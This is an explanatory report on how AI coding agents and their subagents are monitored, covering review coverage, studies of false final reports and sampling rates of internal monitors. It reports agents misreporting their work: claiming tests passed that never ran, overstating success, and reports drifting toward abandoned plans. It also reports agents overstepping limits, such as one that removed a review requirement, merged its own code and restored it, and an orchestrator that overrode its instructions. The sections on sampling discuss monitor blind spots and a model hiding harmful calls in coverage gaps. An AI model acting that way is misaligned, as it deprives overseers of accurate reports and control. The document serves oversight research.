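# Monitoring AI agents when the content that matters lies below the final output

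## What lies beneath an AI agent's final output?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it stops. A tool call is one action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request to a website. When the agent stops, it writes the user a final report on what it did. Because agents can delete files, send messages and install software, the organisations that run them often add a monitor, which is a model, program or person that reads the agent's work and flags or blocks what looks wrong.

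Monitors differ in how much they read. Some read only the agent's final report, some read every action the agent took, and some also read the files and code those actions left behind. A mistake or harmful step can appear at any of these levels, and a monitor that doesn't read that far down will catch it only if the levels it does read show signs of it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps of a typical agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until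 the model produces a message and no further call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. The transcript is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results.

An agent's closing message is a small part of its output. As Bolin notes, the main output is often the code that the agent writes or edits on the user's machine. The closing message may be one sentence saying that a requested file now exists. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud-based coding agents on GitHub, contains 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 for each session with a log. File operations such as viewing, editing and searching make up 39.9% of these calls, and shell commands make up another 37.4%.

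A user who watches an agent work sees somewhat more than its final message. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using representative sizes in tokens (words or pieces of words). The user's terminal shows the agent's code edits in full but little of what the agent reads. When the agent reads a source file of 2,400 tokens, the terminal shows one line with the file's name. When a test run produces 1,200 tokens of output, the terminal shows the number of passes.

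Everything the agent reads also takes up room in its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. When the conversation grows too long, the harness compacts it, replacing the older material with a shorter version.

### Subagents

An agent, called the orchestrator, can start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. To the orchestrator, this is another tool call, in which it sends a written task and receives text back.

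According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent starts with the written task, its own standing instructions and usually the project's instruction file. It does not get the conversation so far or the files that the orchestrator has already read. It runs its own loop with its own tool calls, and the harness stores its transcript in a separate file. Only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. Anthropic warns developers that the orchestrator may then condense that message further in its own reply. In the simulated session, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420. One variant, the fork, starts with a copy of the whole conversation, but its steps still stay out of the orchestrator's context. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent announce* documents much the same arrangement in another agent product, which passes up the subagent's final answer but not its tool output.

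Subagents can start subagents of their own. Suppose a reviewing subagent starts a separate checker for each problem it finds. The checkers report to the reviewer, and only the reviewer's summary reaches the top-level agent.

Developers have good practical reasons to use subagents. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a long context slows the model's responses and costs more, so it helps to give a side question to a subagent that can read dozens of files and return a paragraph. Subagents can also run in parallel, so independent subtasks take only as long as the slowest one. A developer can limit a subagent's tools, for example by letting a reviewer read code but not change it. *Sequential subagents*, a UT Austin lecture, adds that a fresh reviewer can judge more independently because it has no earlier choices of its own to defend. Not every team needs subagents.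 *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of an in-house system, lists context management and concurrent work as the most likely reasons to want them, but reports that they were not particularly important to the company's workflows until the company began calling models from ordinary code.

Isolating subagents keeps the orchestrator's context short, but it also makes the work harder to check, because a reviewer who reads only the orchestrator's transcript doesn't see the subagents' steps.

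How often agents delegate work to subagents depends on the product and the model. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging, and found that the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of the Claude Code sessions. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes questions about large code repositories, a task that suits delegation. On these questions, two Claude models started a subagent in 96.5% and 98.9% of trials, while two Gemini models with a comparable tool did so in 1.1% and 0.3%. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code and found delegation in only 44 of 746 tasks, or 5.9%. Some of the gap between 48% and 5.9% comes from the different users, and some from counting sessions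 in one study and tasks in the other. The engineer's sessions had about 18 tasks each, so a large share of sessions can include delegation even if few tasks do.

### An example with 150 calls

In a hypothetical run, an orchestrator makes 20 tool calls, four of which start subagents. Each subagent makes 25 calls, and one subagent uses one of its calls to start another, which makes 30. In total, six agents make 20 + (4 × 25) + 30 = 150 calls. The run also produces a spreadsheet with a document embedded in it, and a script that imports three packages (bundles of ready-made code, usually written by other people).

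A monitor that reads only the final report reads none of the 150 calls, and one that reads the whole orchestrator transcript reads 20, or 13%. The transcript also gives a second-hand account of another 100, because it includes the four written tasks and the four returned results. It contains nothing about the 30 calls at the bottom unless the subagent in the middle mentioned them.

This run is heavy by the standards of the available data, with more than three times as many calls as the average session in *AgentLogs*. The delegated tasks that Vartziotis and colleagues could trace averaged 12.6 model requests. The 13% is calculated from an illustrative example and is not a measured rate.

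### The object graph

An artifact is anything a run leaves behind or passes on, such as a file, attachment, script or commit. The object graph consists of all the transcripts, tool results and artifacts of a run, with links showing which items produced or contain others. Six kinds of link cover most of these relationships.

| Link | Meaning | In the 150-call run |
|---|---|---|
| Started | One agent launched another | Orchestrator to each of its four subagents |
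| Read | An agent took in the content of a file, page or message | Subagent to a source file it opened |
| Wrote | An agent created or changed an artifact | Agent to the spreadsheet |
| Contains | One artifact holds another | Spreadsheet to the embedded document |
| Imports | Code loads other code | Script to its three packages |
| Executes | A command or program runs an artifact | Shell command to the script |

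The "started" links alone form a tree with the orchestrator at the root. Adding the other links turns the tree into a more general graph, because two subagents can read the same file and one can run what another wrote. Some links also involve events after the run ends. For example, if a user executes the script next week, the packages load then.

The idea has a longer history in data provenance, the study of where data came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) builds on W3C PROV, a web standard for describing how things came to exist, and treats an agent's run as a graph of artifacts and steps. Its relations "use" and "generate" correspond roughly to reading and writing. "Derive" means that one piece of content is a transformation of another, and "trigger" links a step to what caused it. The paper deliberately excludes order in time from these relations, because a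 step can follow another without depending on it.

Links also differ in how far a monitor can trust them. The survey distinguishes links that the harness logs as they happen, links that a person or a model infers afterwards, and links that the agent only declares. Wang and colleagues rank declared links as the weakest kind of evidence. For example, a statement in the final report that the tests passed is a declaration, and the logged test output two levels down is better evidence.

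Inferred links can rest on simple rules. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) builds a graph of tool calls, outputs and artifacts. It links an output to a later call if a distinctive string, such as a web address or file path, appears in exactly one output and then again in the call's arguments. Such a match shows that the string was reused, but not that the output caused the call.

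### Review scope and coverage

The review scope is the part of the object graph that a monitor actually reads. Coverage is the share of the graph that falls within that scope, and a coverage figure says little until someone states the unit. Let V be everything in the graph, S the review scope, and w(x) the weight of an item x. Then

coverage = (sum of w(x) over S) ÷ (sum of w(x) over V).

The formula counts tool calls if each call has a weight of 1, and text if the weight is the number of tokens. A monitoring team might instead give weight only to consequential actions, those that delete data, send something out or install software. Suppose the 150-call run has five of these. A monitor on the orchestrator's transcript covers all five if the orchestrator makes them and none if the subagent at the bottom does, though it covers 13% of all calls either way. The count of consequential actions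 probably matters most for safety, but it is also the hardest to produce, since someone has to decide which calls are consequential before reading them.

Coverage can also mean the share of an organisation's agent sessions that a monitor reviews. A company that runs a monitor over every orchestrator transcript can truthfully report that it reviews 100% of sessions.

The trace from Vartziotis and colleagues shows how much these figures differ in real use. They were studying energy consumption and ran no monitor, but their counts show how much someone reading every main transcript would have covered.

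| Unit of counting | 150-call run | Trace of Vartziotis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with some review | 1 of 1 (100%) | 42 of 42 (100%) |
| Tasks with every agent's transcript in scope | 0 of 1 (0%) | 702 of 746 (94%) |
| Calls | 20 of 150 tool calls (13%) | 3,723 of 5,161 model requests (72%) |
| Tokens | Not specified | At most 93.6% |

The 72% is also an upper bound, because the researchers could not reconstruct nine of the 17 subagents that ran in the background. The token figure further overstates the main transcript's share because the study counts text again each time a request re-reads it from the cache, and re-reading makes up 94.8% of the main conversation's tokens. This is the right way to measure computation, but a poor guide to how much distinct text a reviewer would have to read.

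The top-level log would also have been misleading by itself. For each finished subagent, it recorded the usage of only the last internal request, which understated delegated tokens tenfold. Someone working from that log would put subagents at 0.6% of all tokens, when the true share was at least 6.4%, and would credit the main transcript with 97% of model requests. These figures come from one engineer using one product, and the logging may change with the next version, but they show that a top-level log can understate how much activity lies beneath it.

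### Four ways content goes unread

A monitor can miss content below the final report because the content was never recorded, the record has no link to its parent, the monitor did not select it, or the monitor received a shortened version. Identifying the cause matters because reading more of the record cannot recover content that was never recorded.

Records usually go missing where activity leaves the agent framework. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) separates what the framework reports from what the operating system observes. The framework logs that an agent issued a shell command, but this doesn't prove that the program ran. If the command starts a second program that opens an undeclared file and contacts a server, the transcript may contain no record of it. In the 150-call run, the transcripts could show the script starting but nothing about what its three packages did. Recording at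 the operating system level captures some of this missing activity, but Wong and Chen measured median slowdowns of between 62% and 409% on three test workloads. Their portable recorder also samples at intervals, so it can miss short events. Records may also be deleted before an investigator looks for them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default. Coverage figures don't reflect any of this missing content, because it is left out of both the total and the scope.

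Records can also exist without the links needed to trace what happened. Six transcripts in a folder do not show which agent started which, or whose command changed the spreadsheet. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs dependencies from chronological logs and reports structure that a reader could not recover from the raw sequence. Wong and Chen call matching records by timestamp unsafe when several agents run at once, because it can attribute one agent's actions to another. Their matching tool links a command to a process only when exactly one observed process fits. Even that rule fails if the true process is missing from the record and a single wrong candidate remains. Identifiers that the harness writes when it starts a subagent remove much of the guesswork.

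Often, though, a subagent's transcript exists and is linked to the call that started it, but the monitor does not follow the link. Claude Code has a panel where a user can open the tree of subagents, and its developer kit labels each message from a subagent with the call that started it. Yet Anthropic notes in the kit's guide that most of the code examples there print only the final result. In the 150-call run, a monitor that reads only the orchestrator's transcript misses 130 calls. When the transcripts and links already exist, reviewing the missed calls takes money and time more than engineering.

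Shortening is harder to notice because the monitor has opened the right object. The tool that OpenClaw recommends for reading a subagent's history cuts each block of text at 4,000 characters and caps the returned messages at 80 kilobytes. It can also drop older entries and replace an entry that is too large with a marker. The reader can page back for older entries or open the raw file on disk for the full text, but a monitor that calls the tool once may count the transcript as read without having received the end of a long command output. Compaction can also hide text from a reviewer. Bolin explains that when Codex shortens a conversation, the replacement includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of what came before. A reviewer who has only the compacted version cannot read that item.

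## How much of an agent's work does its final report convey?

A final report can omit things the agent did or misstate what it did or achieved. Omissions and falsehoods need to be measured separately, because a two-sentence report can omit a lot and still be entirely true, while a detailed one can include a test result the agent never obtained. Both matter because developers often rely on an agent's summary and a few spot checks instead of reading the full transcript.

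Two studies from autumn 2026 measured omissions and false claims in agents' reports from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions described above. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. More than a third of reports contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support.

### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents wrote about their work with the log of their tool calls. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. A language model split each report into separate claims, for example that the agent had edited a certain file or that all the tests had passed. The researchers then looked for the logged action that each claim referred to. Simple rules, such as searching the log for a file name, settled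 45% of the claims, and a second model call judged most of the others. The score for each session was

omission = 1 − (logged actions that at least one claim matches) ÷ (all logged actions).

Omission is the share of an agent's tool calls that its final report does not cover. Across 5,115 sessions, the mean omission was 0.906 and the median was 0.949. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

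Those two medians explain much of the result. Each claim can match only one action, so a report that makes four claims about 59 actions has an omission of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, however accurate and well chosen the claims are. A sentence about updating twelve test files would count as one match even though it describes twelve edits. An agent could bring the score close to zero only by writing a report about as long as its log, which would defeat the purpose of a report.

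The omission figure also counts every action equally. Users rarely need to know about each file an agent opened, but they need to know if it deleted a folder. Of the 355,942 actions in the corpus, 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to reverse, such as recursive deletes and forced pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no separate omission figure for these commands. Such a figure would probably be more useful for a safety monitor than the overall average.

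The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. They gave a model the report and asked it to list the actions it implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that were listed. The mean score was 0.202 and the median 0.143, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

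Brevity also explains much of this result. If a reader correctly inferred four of 59 actions and listed nothing else, F1 would be 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, even though every listed action was right. A score of 0.2 can therefore come from a list that is accurate but very incomplete.

Reports were almost as sparse when the work went well as when it went badly. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for session length and the numbers of actions and claims. A report's sparseness therefore does little to help a reviewer decide which transcripts to open.

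### Drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover both a plan and a log from 2,646 sessions, and found that agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. To see whether reports reflected such changes, they turned the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) into sequences of action types and calculated

repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L),

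where C(R, X) is the share of the report's steps that also appear in X in the same order. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests. In its report, the agent claims to have edited the file and run the tests. Both steps appear in the plan, so C(R, P) is 1. Only the edit appears in the log, so C(R, L) is 0.5, and the repair score is 0.5.

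Across the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the median repair score was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55, and adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed this relationship. Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans, and to resemble the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

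The data do not show why. The researchers suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that agents may anchor their summaries to the plan. The second explanation seems plausible because a plan is already a short description of the task that the agent can easily reuse. Neither explanation requires intent to deceive.

Measurement error could also contribute. The researchers classified plans and reports by their wording, but classified logged actions by tool name and command. If the wording rules misclassified a phrase, the plan could look further from the log than it was, and the report closer to the plan. Whatever the cause, a monitor shouldn't take agreement between a report and a plan as evidence that the agent did the work.

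### Claims with no matching action

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often reports made claims that the log did not support. Their model judge's estimate was 35.3%, but the judge failed its validation test. When the researchers coded 99 claims by hand, their labels matched the judge's on only 56%. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

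The judge's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 67% of the sampled claims, compared with 36% in the human coding. The researchers therefore call the 35.3% a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. With agreement this poor, the figure is weak evidence even as a lower bound. The omission result is more reliable, because a lenient judge would match too many claims to actions and so understate omission.

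One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained no test run, only text searches of the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes) when it had only inspected the results of some automated checks.

### How often reports contain false claims

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used human annotation to measure how common unfaithful reports were. They randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions, which yielded 435 usable reports, one per session. One author checked each report against the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the annotations. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established, but the absence of a test was not enough by itself.

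By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two reports had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share could be higher, because the researchers kept all 435 reports in the denominator, including those with claims they could not settle.

To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. They classified 339 claims from these cases.

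| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent said all its changes were in place, but some of the page's controls still used the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating the cause |
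| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said a new fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested an older version |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fit several categories. They cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. A user will often notice that a promised feature doesn't work, but may never question a wrong count or a plausible explanation, so the mix of errors in ordinary reports could be different.

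Some of these false claims accompanied real and successful checks. In one session, an agent had to update a pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported the task done. However, it had pushed to a new branch of the main project, while the pull request drew its code from the contributor's own copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

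A monitor that confirmed the tests had run and passed would have found nothing wrong, because the false claim was about the code's delivery, which the tests didn't check. To catch the error, the monitor would have had to compare the push's destination with the pull request's branch.

In the challenged cases, following up on such errors took a median of three user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time (means of 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes). These figures don't cover false claims that nobody noticed.

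### Checking each claim against the transcript

Yang and colleagues then built an automated checker called FaithDetector. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the transcript and return a verdict with evidence. The four categories guide the comparison. For example, it checks whether a test result applies to the version named in the report, and whether the agent finished every part of a task it called complete.

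In the baseline, the same model received the same reports and transcripts, and its only instruction was to find any unfaithful claims in the report. The researchers compared both methods on 2,356 claims whose status the annotators could settle. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
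| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2.24%) | 78 (4.17%) |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for the two classes) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Both methods had access to the transcript, so FaithDetector's advantage came from how it checked the claims. The baseline missed 40% of the unfaithful claims. In one session, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the baseline found no clear problem.

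The experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. FaithDetector had the categories and had to judge every claim, whereas the baseline could answer more loosely and might have mentioned only the problems that stood out. The researchers also warn that their annotations and the detector may share errors. Both the categories and the test reports came from SWE-chat, so the detector could do worse on reports from other sources.

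Unfaithful claims also tend to cluster in the same reports. About one in five of the settled claims was unfaithful, and at least 336 of the 484 unfaithful claims came from the 57 reports that had three or more. One unfaithful claim is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the report closely.

Model judges did much worse in an earlier test. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service tasks in which a program could check whether the agent had changed the database as required. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those (36% of failures, or 6% of all runs) the agent claimed success. Advani asked five models to read the transcripts and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The best result was an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC measures how often a judge ranks a false success as more suspicious than a real one, and guessing would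 score 0.5.

The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion. Removing the closing message, providing a checklist and supplying the full task specification all failed to raise the score above 0.65. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

Advani's results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues because the experiments differed in several ways. Advani used older models, asked for one verdict on the whole task and compared the answers with the state of a database. Yang and colleagues used a newer model, asked about individual claims and compared the answers with annotations made from the transcript. The newer model probably explains some of the improvement, since Advani's checklist did not fix the older models' poor judgments.

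Advani also found that false success accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the outcome independently. Independent checking may discourage false claims, though the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

### Other estimates from overlapping data

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to an agent's work. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. That figure is a share of objections, not of all sessions or reports, and it excludes any false claim that the developer believed or fixed without objecting.

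The rate of these episodes fell over time, but inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. This increase was not statistically significant within either code-editor sessions or command-line sessions. Inaccurate reporting made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in code-editor sessions (20.36%), and command-line sessions were concentrated later in the study. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from the changing mix of sessions.

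Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, used a model judge to search whole transcripts for overselling, which it defines as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. It rated 1.8% of sessions as severe, meaning the conduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into production. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work, it found overselling in 5.7% and rated 0.1% as severe. The users and tasks differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but the gap shows that a rate from SWE-chat may not apply to another organisation.

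Transluce counted different things from Yang and colleagues, so its 34.7% should not be read as a replication of their 37.24%. Transluce included misleading statements anywhere in a session, even if the agent corrected them later, while Yang and colleagues examined one report per session. Transluce also counted a claim that tests had passed as overselling if the transcript contained no test run, whereas Yang and colleagues required more than the absence of a test run.

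Transluce also looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without permission. It found this in 14.7% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions, with 1.9% severe. In one severe case, an agent removed a project's review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user, whose detailed review rules gave the agent more opportunities to break them.

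Some omissions are as misleading as falsehoods. For example, an agent may say that a pull request is ready to merge without mentioning that it never started the required reviews. Transluce found such cases harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm that something did not happen. Reviewing only part of the transcript therefore makes these omissions much harder to catch.

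| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Share of logged actions missing from the report | 90.6% on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% of 435 |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer objections that involved inaccurate reporting | 22.58% of 16,118 |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with overselling | 34.7% of 4,788 |

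Some of these four studies share data sources. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, and 5,785 of the sessions in the study by Tang and colleagues came from the same corpus. Yang and colleagues drew their 339 classified claims from cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled. Agreement between the studies can show that different methods find similar problems in these sessions, but it provides little evidence about whether the problems are equally common elsewhere.

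SWE-chat has other biases besides its reliance on developers who opted in. Baumann and colleagues explain that a session may never enter the corpus if the developer abandons the agent's output entirely. Some of the worst failures are probably missing as a result. The sessions in Tang and colleagues' SWE-chat sample date from January to April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 78% of those that Transluce checked for overselling. Newer agents may report their work either more accurately or less accurately.

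None of the SWE-chat studies compares agents with human developers, who also leave things out and make mistakes when they describe their work. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how closely pull request descriptions resembled the code changes in meaning, and agents scored about as well as humans or slightly better. But this similarity is a weak test of whether a description is true, because a description of a bug fix can closely resemble the code whether or not the fix works.

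### Missing evidence on other work and on subagents

All the direct measurements of final reports come from coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered two collections of data on other kinds of computer use, but one recorded actions without any text from the agent, and they did not process the other in time. Advani found false claims of success in customer-service tasks too, but the tasks were simulated, and Advani did not measure how much of the work a report covered.

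The studies also don't separate work done by subagents from work done by the main agent. SWE-chat includes subagent transcripts only where the agent product supports this, according to Baumann and colleagues. Tang and colleagues merged subagent output into the main agent's turns, and Yang and colleagues left subagents' summaries to future research. The gap is substantial because delegation is common in SWE-chat.

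Missing subagent records could distort both kinds of measurement. In the 150-call run described above, suppose the final report makes four claims, each matching one of the orchestrator's calls. Omission is 0.80 when measured against the orchestrator's 20 calls and 0.97 when measured against all 150. A true claim about tests could also look false if a subagent ran them and the judge's log did not include the subagent's calls.

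The orchestrator may also base its report on a subagent's summary that omits important results, or it may misrepresent a result it received. In one session that Transluce examined, an orchestrator saw that a subagent had failed, made the changes itself, against its instructions, and marked the work as a success.

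## How often do deployed monitors miss nested work?

No published study appears to measure how often deployed monitors miss some of the work done by agents and their subagents. A researcher would need a complete record of that work for a large set of real runs, along with a record of what the monitor received. Outsiders rarely get either record, and developers with gaps in their logging don't have a complete record of the work themselves.

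The best partial evidence concerns two companies that monitor the agents their own staff use. Anthropic has published the rates at which it samples different kinds of internal traffic, and outside researchers have estimated how much of OpenAI's internal traffic its monitor was meant to read. These figures don't separate subagents from the agents that started them, so they put only loose limits on how much nested work goes unread.

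### What Anthropic's monitors read

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. The main system works offline, reading logged work afterwards, so it can't stop an action in progress as the action-by-action checks in Claude Code can. Two commentaries give the same sampling rates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description in condensed form, and a security blog's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts the rates in a table.

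Anthropic samples completions, which are what the model writes at each step of the agent loop, including its reasoning and any tool calls. One monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only the completion. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt, which is everything in the model's context at that step.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
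| Completions with extended thinking (written reasoning) from the most common agent harnesses | All | Completion |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | Completion |
| Steps in the most common coding harnesses where a tool call might have a serious effect | 25% | Prompt and completion |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | Prompt and completion |
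| Remaining traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently | Prompt and completion |

Both monitors cover most, but not all, internal users. Anthropic also covers everything that the completion-only monitor flags, presumably by passing it to the other monitor. It does not monitor some non-coding use offline, although it logs most of that use.

The first row covers every step, but only the agent's side of it. A completion-only monitor receives the agent's request to run the tests but not the results. If the agent later reports 14 pending items when there were 10, the monitor has no list to check the number against. Many of the false claims described earlier would be hard to catch this way.

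The other monitor has much more to go on. A step sampled late in a run brings with it nearly everything the agent did before, unless the harness has compacted the older material. This probably explains why, according to the security blog, about half of the tokens from agent harnesses reach the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point, even though it samples at most a quarter of the steps. Suppose a transcript has 25 calls of equal length and every fifth call counts as potentially serious. Sampling a quarter of those five calls would, on average, put 54% of the transcript in front of the monitor. (This is an illustration, not Anthropic's own calculation.)

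This overlap helps only within one agent's context, so a monitor can see a subagent's calls only by sampling a step from the subagent itself. Sampling by step has one advantage for nested work, because a subagent's requests go to a model just as the orchestrator's do. A call three levels down should therefore have the same chance of selection as one at the top, if it comes from a covered user and falls in the same traffic category. But a single step from a subagent may not contain information about who started the subagent or why.

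### What a sample can find

Suppose a monitor samples calls independently at rate p and reads each one without its prompt. The chance that it reads at least one call in a run of n calls is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A monitor that randomly reads 0.2% of calls has a 26% chance (1 − 0.998^150) of reading at least one call in the 150-call run. If only one of those calls is harmful, the chance of reading it is still 0.2%, because the other 149 calls only add to the chance of reading a harmless one.

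| Sampling rate | Chance of reading at least one of 150 calls | Chance of reading one particular call | Harmful calls needed for a 95% chance of reading one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Almost 100% | 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 99.95% | 5% | 59 |
| 0.2% | 26% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 3% | 0.02% | 14,978 |

Sampling at a low rate can still catch common problems. If agents across a company make the same kind of harmful call 1,500 times, a 0.2% sample will almost certainly include at least one. Anthropic's argument that it would notice serious misalignment relies partly on such repetition. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model would have to think about a harmful plan many times before succeeding once, and monitors would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz doubts that the early signs would look different from the lesser misbehaviour the company already sees and tolerates. The argument is weakest for an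 action that does damage the first time, such as deleting a shared folder.

The formula assumes that harmful calls are as likely as harmless ones to fall in the sample. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. If a model did so and concentrated its harmful calls in those gaps, the figures in the table would be too optimistic.

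Some harm is visible only when a reviewer sees two calls together. For example, one call may download an ordinary-looking file and a later call may run it with access to a password. If the monitor sees no prompts and samples each call independently at rate p, its chance of reading both calls is p². That chance is 6.25% at a sampling rate of 25% and four in a million at 0.2%.

Reading prompts as well as completions improves these odds if one agent made both calls. The subagent at the bottom of the 150-call run makes 30 calls. Its first call appears in its own completion and in the prompts of the 29 later calls, so the monitor has 30 chances to see it. With a 0.2% sampling rate, this raises the chance of seeing that call from 0.2% to 5.8%. The last call appears only in its own completion, so its chance stays at 0.2%. If one subagent downloads the file and another runs it, neither subagent's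 prompt will contain both calls unless one describes its part to the other.

A developer could instead sample 0.2% of runs and read every call in them. This takes the same amount of reading on average, but the monitor finds different things.

| At a rate of 0.2%, without prompts | Sampling single calls | Sampling whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average calls read per 150-call run | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of reading at least one call | 26% | 0.2% |
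| Chance of reading one particular call | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of reading two particular calls | 0.0004% | 0.2% |

Sampling single calls works better when there are many harmful calls and any one of them would reveal the problem, because the sample covers far more runs. Sampling whole runs works better when a reviewer needs context to recognise the harm. The two methods work equally well when the harm is in a single call that is plainly harmful by itself.

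The benefit of sampling whole runs depends on what the developer counts as a run. If a run means only the orchestrator's transcript, the monitor will miss the 30 calls at the bottom at any sampling rate. If each agent's transcript counts as a separate run, the monitor will have every step of any subagent it selects, but the chance of selecting both a given subagent and its orchestrator is again p². To avoid both problems, the developer can sample top-level run identifiers and include every agent underneath, if the harness has logged which agents belong to each run.

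### From a sampled call to a human reviewer

A monitor that reads a harmful call may still not recognise it, and a later filter may throw out a correct alarm. The chance of catching a harmful call is therefore a product:

chance sampled × chance flagged once sampled × chance the filter keeps it × chance the reviewer recognises it.

Anthropic's offline system has all of these stages. Its two monitors flag whatever looks suspicious, then a second stage removes common kinds of false alarm and uses summaries to pick out the most worrying actions. Researchers at the company then read about 50 trajectories (the series of steps an agent took) a week.

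According to Mowshowitz, the first stage performs well in Anthropic's tests. The second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also loses most of the true positives. Mowshowitz argues that this would be tolerable if the losses were random, since the monitor would still catch a recurring problem eventually. It would be much worse if the second stage consistently discarded one kind of misbehaviour, because the monitor would then miss repeated instances too.

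The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose the prompt-and-completion monitor samples 25% of a certain type of call, flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, and passes them to a filter that keeps 40%. Only 9% of the harmful calls reach a person by this route. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, only 0.07% do. The 90% and 40% are invented for the example, but whatever the real values, the sampling rate is an upper limit on the share of harmful calls the monitor can catch.

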